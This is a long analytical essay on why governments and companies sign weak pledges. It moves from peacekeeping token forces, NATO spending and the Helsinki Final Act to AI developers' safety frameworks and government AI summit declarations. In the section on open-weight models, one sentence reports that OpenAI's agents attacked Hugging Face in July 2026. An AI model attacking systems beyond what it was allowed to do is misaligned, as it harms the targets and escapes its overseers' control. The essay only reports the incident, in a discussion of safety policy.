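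The UN also has little power to refuse token contributions or bargain for larger ones, because it depends on member states for money and political support as well as troops. Coleman and Li judge it far less able than NATO to persuade a government to deploy more troops. A review also titled *Token Forces* (2024), in the journal *International Peacekeeping*, calls the book's analysis of the UN's reasoning convincing but suggests that its account of how the practice spread from state to state could be stronger.

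#### What they cost and add

Token forces rarely add much military capability. They can bring national quarrels into working units, and each new contributor adds another government that wants a say in how the mission runs. A UN force commander in Lebanon said in 2012 that he would ideally have single-country battalions. He could manage with national companies of around 150 troops, but recommended anything smaller only for specific tasks. The most serious problem may be that a country able to send a battalion can send five officers instead and still appear on the list of contributors.

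On the other hand, a mission with many contributors has more governments willing to defend it politically. Good staff officers can matter too, though Coleman and Li call their importance contested. The UN officials whom the International Peace Institute (2020) interviewed all valued European and Canadian contributions, and described the contingents and staff officers as professional and well trained. Because they were praising large units as well as individuals, their comments do not show how much a handful of officers adds. The contributing countries complained that the UN underused their assets and skills.

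There is therefore better evidence on how common token forces are than on how much they help or harm. Dorussen wanted a deeper analysis of their impact and pointed out that the study leaves out police and civilian staff.

It is clearer that countries share the danger unequally. In most missions a few countries supply most of the troops, so they take most of the added risk when the Security Council gives a mission a riskier military task. Most of these countries have no seat on the Council. A voter in a token-contributing country who wants the UN to "do more" is mostly asking more of other countries' soldiers.

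UN peacekeeping has shrunk since the period the study covers. Campbell and Cunningham count 11 remaining missions, down from more than 20 at the peak in the mid-1990s. Coleman and Li say that token contributors have mostly been able to stay while large contributors have had to cut back, some to token size. The share of token forces can therefore rise even if no government has become less willing to contribute, so anyone who uses that share to measure commitment has to check how large the missions are.

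### The Iraq coalition of 2003

Some countries support a military coalition without sending even a token force. When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 without explicit authorisation from the Security Council, the White House published a list of supporting countries, which soon grew to nearly fifty. American and British troops did most of the fighting, with smaller contingents from Australia and Poland. Many of the others offered political support, and at least six had no army to send: Costa Rica, Iceland, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Palau and the Solomon Islands.

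The incentive that Coleman and Li describe appeared here in a purer form. The Bush administration needed to show that it was not acting alone, and a country without soldiers added one name to its list of supporters, the same as a country with a large army. The small states gained some goodwill in Washington and seemed to give up nothing for it.

Costa Rica, which abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has declared itself neutral, was on the US list of countries supporting the invasion of Iraq. A law student, Luis Roberto Zamora, challenged the government's support in court, as did the national ombudsman and the bar association. In September 2004 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court ruled that the support was incompatible with the constitution and with the country's commitments under international law. It ordered the government to have Costa Rica taken off the list, and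 the United States removed it. The listing had committed Costa Rica to no military action, but it gave citizens a specific official act to challenge in a court that had the power to undo it.

### Two weak texts that gained force

In September 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO's leaders agreed in Wales that members spending less than 2% of GDP on defence would "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. Under this wording, a government could miss the target by a wide margin and still say it had kept the promise. Only the United States, Britain and Greece met the 2% guideline that year. NATO estimates that all 31 members with armed forces met it in 2025 (Iceland, the thirty-second member, has none). In June 2025 the allies adopted a new target of 5% of GDP by 2035, including 3.5% for core defence.

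The pledge was stronger than its wording for two reasons. First, NATO publishes every member's percentage each year, calculated by a common definition, so any shortfall is public. Second, the United States had the means to put pressure on the other members. American presidents of both parties had complained about European spending for decades, and Donald Trump went further by suggesting that the United States might not defend allies that paid too little, a threat that small allies could not dismiss.

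The pledge does not explain the whole increase, however. In 2022, eight years after Wales, NATO counted only seven members at 2%. The sharpest rise followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, and frightened governments would have spent more even without a pledge. Spending by the European members and Canada had begun to grow again in 2015, so the pledge and American pressure may have had some effect before the invasion, alongside the shock of Russia's annexation of Crimea. After 2022, the 2% figure gave governments that wanted to spend more an agreed target, and the others had to justify falling short of it.

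The share of GDP that an ally spends on defence does not measure what it contributes to the common defence. Greece spent more than 2% in 2014, but its GDP had shrunk in an economic collapse, and it arms itself largely with Turkey, a fellow member, in mind. The joint-products account explains this, and also why Poland and the three Baltic states now spend a larger share of GDP than the United States does, although the 1966 theory predicts that small allies will rely on the large one. These four countries are close to Russia, so their spending protects them first.

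The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975, set no numerical targets and was not a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and in return it accepted passages on human rights and on contact between people across the divided continent. It had little reason to expect trouble from these passages, since it already ignored the many rights in its own constitution.

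Two provisions of the Final Act mattered later. The governments that signed it confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights, and each undertook to publish the text at home. Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to collect reports of violations and pass them to the other governments that had signed. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77, a declaration that began to circulate in January 1977, called on the government to honor the Final Act and two UN human rights covenants it had ratified. Its signers presented themselves as citizens asking the state to follow rules it had accepted, which was harder to dismiss than a call for revolution.

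The states had also agreed to meet again, first in Belgrade in 1977 and then in Madrid and Vienna. Western delegations used these meetings to raise the cases of imprisoned dissidents. The Soviet Union could not simply walk out, because it wanted trade and arms control from the West.

None of this protected the people who invoked the text. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and sentenced him the following year to seven years in a labour camp. The remaining members of the Moscow group disbanded it in 1982. The Soviet Union did not release political prisoners in large numbers until 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had his own economic and political reasons to seek better relations with the West. The Final Act gave dissidents a shared language and an audience abroad, but it is hard to say how much it hastened change.

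NATO's result depended on more than published figures. Its members also had an agreed level to meet and an ally that could make them regret falling short. The UN publishes how many people each country has in each mission, so anyone can discover that a government has sent six officers. But there is no agreed level that would make six too few, and hardly anyone presses the government to send more. The Helsinki signatories had no such level either, but their citizens could compare an arrest with a printed promise, and other governments would hear about it at the next meeting. The two million Americans who petitioned for the Pact of 1928 had no shortfall to point to until a war broke out, and no later meeting at which a minister would have to answer for one.

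## Why smaller AI developers sign safety pledges

Seven of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 were well behind the leading American developers. Tech Monitor counted Mistral, South Korea's Naver, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu among the smaller players. The other three were G42, also from the Emirates, Canada's Cohere and the American start-up Inflection AI. Nvidia joined later, as did three more small developers, 01.AI and MiniMax from China and the American coding start-up Magic. "Small" here refers to a company's position in AI, not its number of employees. Naver runs South Korea's biggest search engine, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is a listed company.

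### What they promised, and who published

The Seoul text gave each signatory until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish its safety framework. In AGORA's copy, the framework must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them and describe what the company will do if it reaches one, up to and including abandoning the model. Home governments were to have input on the thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish, but in both cases only "as appropriate".

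By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, the evaluator that now has staff inside Anthropic. The twelve included eight of the ten larger or leading developers but only four of the ten small ones. The other six small developers (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu) had published none. Of the two remaining larger companies, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. Nvidia, also one of the larger companies, published late. An earlier copy of the index listed its framework as missing when eleven other signatories had published theirs.

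Zhipu (Z.ai) and Mistral still had not published full safety frameworks by the middle of 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, used evidence up to 3 June. It recorded no published framework for Z.ai and urged Mistral to publish "a full safety framework", so Mistral may have had a partial one. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.ai had published no framework for GLM-5.2, its June model, and had not answered questions from the news site TechCrunch. The finding on the other four developers dates from December 2025, so it is worth checking METR's current index before repeating it.

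A company may also publish a framework that differs from the one it promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each framework contains, and three of these closely match the core of the Seoul text.

| Small developer | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
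| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the twenty signatories had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A "no" in the first column doesn't prove a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. METR also recorded only whether each element was present, so a "yes" doesn't show that the element is any good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the same twelve documents, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 54%, three times the current median of about 18%.

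### A place on the list

Prestige is the benefit that the signatories came closest to admitting. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) called the sixteen "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". TII's chief executive was delighted to join "the other global AI players", and G42's chief technology officer was proud to join the coalition. Such statements are common at summits, so they are weak evidence of what persuaded anyone to sign. Signing did put Mistral, then barely a year old, on the same list as Google and Microsoft.

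Signing also gave a company a chance to argue about what safety means. On the day he signed, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed a turn towards "the most pressing concerns", including misinformation, data security and bias. He wanted companies to put most effort into the risks most likely to cause problems. Cohere's framework later took the same approach. According to METR, it covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, while most other frameworks concentrate on weapons and catastrophic cyberattacks.

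The hosts wanted small signatories partly because they increased the number of countries represented. The British press release emphasised the spread of continents in its headline and named Zhipu and TII before the other fourteen signatories. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought an agreement without China would be of limited use. A Chinese developer therefore added more to the list than another Californian one would have, whatever the quality of its models. This helps to explain why the organisers accepted a definition of frontier AI that excused many of the signatories.

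Naver is the most likely case of a company that signed because its own government wanted it to. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, and Naver and Samsung were the only Korean signatories. The British government wrote that the two hosts had "secured" the commitments, so the hosts evidently asked at least some companies to sign. It is an inference that Korean officials pressed Naver in particular, but a natural one, because the absence of Korea's best-known AI developer from a summit in Seoul would have been embarrassing.

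Naver published its framework in June 2024, within a month of the summit and about eight months before the deadline. The document covers misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. But besides the gaps in the table, METR found nothing in it on securing model weights. A company that mainly wanted to satisfy the summit's hosts might well publish something early and light, but so might one that sincerely thought a short framework was enough for its models. The publication record is consistent with either motive.

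TII is a useful comparison because it is part of Abu Dhabi's government research apparatus and hardly needed outside persuasion to sign. By December 2025, it had still not published a framework. If a government's wishes explain its signature, that government seems to have wanted only the announcement.

### National champions and public money

A government may favour one company as its national contender in AI, and a place at an international summit could help a company win or keep that role. Zhipu has official support. In July 2026 the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) praised the model's international rankings and the company's origins in a Tsinghua University research group. This is evidence of Zhipu's standing, but it does not show why the company signed a safety pledge two years earlier, and the achievements Beijing praised were technical.

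Mistral's position is similar. France wanted a European rival to the American developers and was to host the next summit, where the frameworks were due, so it would have been odd for the leading French company to refuse to sign. Yet Mistral missed the deadline and remained the strongest AI company in Europe. The Future of Life Institute placed it last of nine companies on safety, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. A national champion does not appear to need a safety framework to stay in favour.

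The evidence that small developers sign to win public contracts or funding is weaker still. Mistral sells to governments, and the Future of Life Institute lists it among the companies seeking defence partnerships. A signature on a safety pledge might reassure an official who has to defend the purchase. But if public buyers had insisted on seeing the framework, Mistral would have had a strong commercial reason to write one. Its failure to publish one may mean that few buyers asked or that the signature alone was enough for them, but both explanations are guesses.

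### Chips

G42 had the clearest material interest in looking responsible to foreigners. The United Arab Emirates' plans for AI depended on advanced chips, and since October 2023 American rules had required a licence to export the most advanced ones there. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, backed by a binding security agreement with the American and Emirati governments. G42 signed the Seoul commitments the following month. It published its framework in February 2025, just before the deadline, and is the only small developer with a "yes" in every column of the table above. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

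The sequence fits the theory that G42 was earning trust in Washington, but the connection between the framework and the chips is inferred, and there is reason to doubt that it was close. American officials worried mainly that chips or technology would leak to China. G42's framework does little to settle that worry, because it concentrates on whether the company's models could help people build biological weapons or attack computer systems. The agreement behind Microsoft's investment and the conditions on the export licence address leaks directly. The framework may have made G42 seem more reliable in general, and it would have been little extra burden for a company that was already accepting far more intrusive terms.

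Signing a safety pledge did not protect Zhipu (Z.ai) from US export restrictions. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge, the United States added the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, saying its research helped to modernise the Chinese military. The pledge covered dangerous models, so it did not address the accusation about who used the company's research. The Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai denies military ties.

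### Regulation at home

Companies often make voluntary promises in the hope of avoiding binding rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU's AI Act should rely on codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, a position that suited Mistral. They had largely lost that argument by the time of the Seoul summit. The Council of the European Union gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day companies signed the Seoul commitments. South Korea's parliament passed its own AI law that December. Signing didn't spare Mistral or Naver from regulation, but they may still have signed in the hope that it would.

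Influencing the rules is a more realistic aim. Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's safety chapter applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, so the code, too, can exempt a company that stays behind the leaders.

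### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

In China, the link between a company pledge and the state is documented. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the pledge, and a think tank under the same ministry announced it. Singer notes that Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely, which gives the pledge more weight than its voluntary form suggests.

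The Chinese commitments closely resemble the Seoul text, and Singer found some identical language. AGORA's English version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists six commitments. Companies are to appoint a leader and a team for safety, have experts attack their models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and study the risks of newer systems such as AI agents. The document covers data and infrastructure more fully than the Seoul text does. It also includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which matters because Chinese developers give away so many of their models.

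Signatories will "define realistic safety risk baselines", but the largest omission is a promise to withhold a model that crosses one. They also don't promise to publish a framework, and the text sets no deadlines. Singer infers that Beijing may not have wanted firm red lines because it was counting on AI for economic growth and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, did not want to appear to be overregulating again.

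The companies stated one motive themselves, writing that self-discipline is "key to earning the trust of the global community". Such trust is useful to exporters whose foreign customers worry about Chinese software. The alliance's history suggests a second motive. Its working groups drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and these became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs early may therefore be helping to draft the regulation it will later have to obey, rather than trying to avoid regulation.

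The three Chinese companies on the Seoul list, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, also signed the domestic pledge, and all three were among METR's six without a framework. (The English translation of the pledge lists 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu.) Singer had hoped in January 2025 that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. 01.AI and MiniMax did sign. But a Chinese developer could satisfy its own ministry with the domestic pledge, which required no framework, and nobody abroad had much power to enforce the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework either, according to the Future of Life Institute, but neither was among the twenty Seoul signatories, so they breached no commitment, while Zhipu missed a deadline.

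### Two innocent explanations

A small company may lack the people to write a framework. This is plausible for Inflection, which lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. Even so, in a statement published by the British government, Inflection said it looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" in France.

Limited resources are a weak excuse for the other companies. Magic published a framework when it had about two dozen employees. A short document would have been acceptable, and METR's *Published company policies* provides example drafts, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier, and an invitation to contact METR for help. Carrying out a framework is harder. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons takes specialists and money, and a small developer might hesitate to promise publicly what it can't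 afford to do, but it could have said so. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches if they explain the changes, and a modest framework that was honest about its limits would have kept the promise better than publishing nothing. Z.ai also seems to have the capacity to write one, since it completed the Future of Life Institute's long survey on safety practices in 2026, which Mistral did not.

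Having no frontier model is a better excuse. Few small developers had released a model that would "match or exceed" the most advanced ones by May 2024, so the duties to test models, set thresholds and hold back dangerous releases were nominal for the rest. It is less clear that the definition excuses them from publishing safety frameworks. The companies agreed to publish these to show how they develop frontier models responsibly, so a company with no such model could argue that it has nothing to show. But the British government said in its press release that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" unless they had already done so, and none of the small signatories quoted there claimed an exemption.

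Other companies' behavior supports the British reading. Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic all published safety frameworks, though none of them led the field. Magic promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. Such a framework requires little of a company while it is behind, and lets outsiders know what will happen if it catches up.

Trailing the leaders also becomes a weaker excuse as a company's models improve. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. Read strictly, "match or exceed" still leaves GLM-5.2 outside the commitments, because better closed models existed by then. A company that stays behind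 has no obligations under this wording or the White House text of July 2023, even after its models pass every level of danger that the leaders had worried about.

### Does a small developer's pledge matter?

There is a reasonable argument that a missing safety framework at a smaller company, such as Inflection or TII, matters little. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most advanced models, so the precautions that count are those of the few companies that build them. By the time a smaller company catches up, the world has already lived with the ability for a while.

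The argument depends on how long "a while" is and on what the smaller company does with its model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The lag therefore depends heavily on how it is measured, and it also varies by company. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5 had in August 2025.

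Estimates of the lag in hacking, the ability that worries governments most now, fall in a similar range. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. It did about as well on 70 narrow tasks as the best closed models of February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model from November 2025, though the institute treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

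A lag of this length helps defenders only by giving them time to prepare. Suppose a closed model becomes able to exploit a kind of flaw in January, and hospitals need nine months to fix their systems. The hospitals are exposed for two months if an open model catches up after seven months, and for five months if it catches up after four. Once the weights are public, nobody can watch for misuse or ban customers, and the remaining safeguard, safety training, is often easy to remove.

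GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to remove. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, The Next Web reported, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work backwards to the flaw. Epoch AI later found that the next version, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

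Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. AISI adds that users can run open models privately and that some safety research requires access to the weights. These are good reasons not to treat every open release as reckless, but developers should still say in advance which abilities would make them hold a model back.

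Some small developers' safety pledges are fairly unimportant, but others matter a great deal. How much a pledge matters depends more on how many months the company's best model trails the leaders, and whether the company releases the weights, than on its payroll or revenue. By those measures, a framework from Z.ai would matter more than one from IBM.

Z.ai has shown that it can be careful without a pledge requiring it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 the company announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. On the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, the company admits that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai gave something up by waiting, and no pledge had specified the delay.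 But it chose the two weeks itself and had published no threshold, so outsiders could not tell which test result would have made it wait longer or withhold the weights altogether.

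## Why states sign AI safety declarations

The declarations that governments have signed at four AI summits since 2023 required them to do almost nothing, whereas the companies that signed commitments in Seoul at least had to write a document afterwards.

| Text | Signatories | What they do in it | Deadline, money or reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Affirm", "welcome" and "resolve" to cooperate | Another meeting in 2024 |
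| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | "Affirm", "recognize" and "support" | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Agree to develop proposals for assessing AI risks | The following months, with no fixed date |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | "Affirm" a list of priorities | None |
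| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and international organisations | "Believe", "recognise" and "take note" | None |

The verbs help to explain why so many governments could sign. Affirming or recognising something only states an opinion, which leaves a government with nothing to carry out. "Resolve" is stronger, but in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* the signatories resolve only to work together and to support research, and they accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. Officials understood that the later texts required little of signatories. Six days before the Paris summit opened, the Council of the European Union was already putting the summit statement through a written procedure as a non-binding instrument, or "NBI", according to its *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial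 intelligence* (2025).

Signatory counts should be dated, because governments can sign after a summit ends. ThePrint listed 58 countries for the Paris text, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later listed 61. For New Delhi, Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) listed 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91. The rise from Bletchley to New Delhi doesn't prove that support tripled, since Britain had invited only a small group of countries.

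The ministers in Seoul came closest to accepting a task when, according to techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*, 27 nations agreed to develop proposals over the coming months for assessing AI risks. But nobody had to report on progress, and the Paris statement nine months later contained no agreed thresholds. According to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, its signatories had instead "identified priorities and launched concrete actions" on the public interest and digital divides. The International Energy Agency made one of the few dated promises in Paris, to launch an observatory on AI's energy use on 10 April.

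The most useful results of the Bletchley summit came alongside the declaration. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government reported that it had launched an AI Safety Institute, commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI led by the researcher Yoshua Bengio, and encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. Britain could have done all of this without 27 other signatures, but the summit gave it a deadline and an audience.

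### What a refusal reveals

Signing such a text has so few downsides for a government that refusing is often more informative than signing. A government that refuses accepts some bad press, so it must either dislike something in the text or want an audience to see it refuse.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the Trump administration has kept that position. In November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet his government had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Fortune described the Indian summit as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments, which suggests that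 the administration will sign a declaration if it sees no hint of regulation there. It may also have wanted to please India.

Britain gave a different reason for not signing in Paris. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. In effect, Britain was complaining that the text was too weak, which is at least consistent with its spending on its own institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute that same week. But Britain also signed the New Delhi text, which is no clearer about governance and no tougher on security. Critics suspected that Britain had simply followed the Americans in Paris, which the government denied, and its conduct is consistent with either explanation.

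Refusals matter more in military AI, where some of the governments asked to sign own the weapons. Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three declarations since 2023. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, counted more than 50 countries that endorsed the first, from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 that endorsed the second, from Seoul in 2024. Only 40 had endorsed the third by late February 2026, three weeks after the summit in A Coruña, Spain. The *A Coruña Declaration* page from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since listed 45.

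Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third text, the A Coruña principles. Both had supported the first text, and the United States had also supported the second. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage testing, clear chains of command and some sharing of information about national oversight, with an exception for national security. They are not legally binding and set no deadlines for signatories.

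The two leading powers may have refused to sign because they had the most to give up. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports another reason for the low number of signatures. Several attendees and delegates told her that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreements. If they are right, part of the fall in signatures reflects that tension rather than countries' views on autonomous weapons.

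The commitment also means very different things for the 45 states on the list. Iceland has no armed forces and Panama abolished its army, so principles on military AI have almost no practical effect on them. The same principles could restrict real decisions for Ukraine, which is using AI in drones against Russia, or Turkey, which exports drones. Russia, India and Israel, which all have advanced weapons programmes, are not on the list. Which states are listed is therefore a better guide than the total to how much of the world's military AI the text covers.

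### What signing does for a government at home

Prestige for the host is the best-documented use of these declarations, because hosts advertise it. Britain's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the meeting the first of its kind and the declaration a landmark. After New Delhi, The Week (India)'s *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presented India as "a key convenor" in global AI policy. Each host also moved the agenda towards its own strengths. Britain, home of Google DeepMind, concentrated on frontier risks, while India turned to development and access. Prestige is only a guess at why the dozens of guests sign, because ministers rarely say that they benefit from being photographed at a summit.

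There is also good evidence that states sign declarations to support industrial policy, though again mainly for hosts. On the eve of the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. In New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the summit a "grand success" and said India had secured infrastructure commitments of more than $250 billion, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Companies may have planned much of this investment anyway. Still, by citing it as proof of success, the minister showed what he wanted from the summit, and an agreed declaration helps present a commercial event as diplomacy.

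The idea that governments sign to avoid passing laws rests more on inference. A week before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he would not rush to regulate AI. Two years later, under another party, the government had still not introduced a bill on frontier models. The summit let ministers show action in the meantime. But Sunak had publicly given a reasonable argument for waiting, that a government can't write sensible laws about something it doesn't yet understand, and he set up an institute to improve that understanding. Other signatories, including the EU and South Korea, legislated anyway. A declaration can take the place of a law that a government doesn't want, but signing one evidently doesn't prevent legislation.

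The wish to reassure worried voters is the hardest motive to show from the declarations themselves, because few people outside the field have heard of them. The clearest evidence for this motive comes from a dispute over a name.

### One dialogue with two names

In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the agreement in ordinary terms. Trump later decided that "artificial intelligence" was a bad name, and on 22 September he ordered officials to use "super intelligence" in government documents (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended three days later, and each government published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed.

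ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of "SI", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" about those of "AI". The announcements are otherwise almost identical, though each government put its own country first and the next meeting was due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. Both governments also promised a channel for warning each other about incidents.

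*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House went further and claimed that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*) but kept using its own. Two days later, a ministry spokesman spoke of the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This wording suited Beijing's claim to speak for countries that the American companies might leave behind.

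The American term, "super intelligence", was aimed at voters. In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) writes that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash against AI and data centres, and that the new label was part of an effort to change public opinion. This is Lawler's interpretation, but Trump came close to confirming it when he complained that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. The effort seems to have failed, at least at first. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, while 9% preferred "super intelligence".

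The two names are easy to defend, since diplomats often let each side describe an agreement in its own language, and it would have been foolish to lose a warning channel over an adjective. The difference does no harm as long as the two governments mean the same thing by an "incident", but there is little public evidence on whether they do. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't reveal who would staff it or what would follow an alert. By contrast, when Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, the published memorandum specified the cable's route, the equipment at each end and which country paid for which stretch.

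The new channel may have a similar technical annex that neither government has published. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be substantive, but so far it is only one side's expectation.

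The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced a commitment that is even harder to check. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. In the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control" and did not mention weapons (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

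Nine months before the Shenzhen promise, the US and Chinese governments had refused to sign a longer text on human responsibility for military AI. In November 2024, however, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower, but officials in either country could later quote it. The Shenzhen promise is recorded only in an interview with a minister from one side, Bessent. In Rediff's account, his wording rules out autonomy only for "major military actions" and doesn't explain which actions are major.

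### Signatures compared with resources

Money and staff may be better evidence than signatures of how seriously a government takes AI safety. The easiest to compare across countries are the AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models or pay for research on their risks. Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* records that ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to set up an international network of these institutes. When the network first met in San Francisco that November, its members were nine countries and the EU. All nine countries had signed at Bletchley, so about a third of the Bletchley countries had joined the network within a year. Germany and Italy, which had agreed to the network in Seoul, took part only through the EU.

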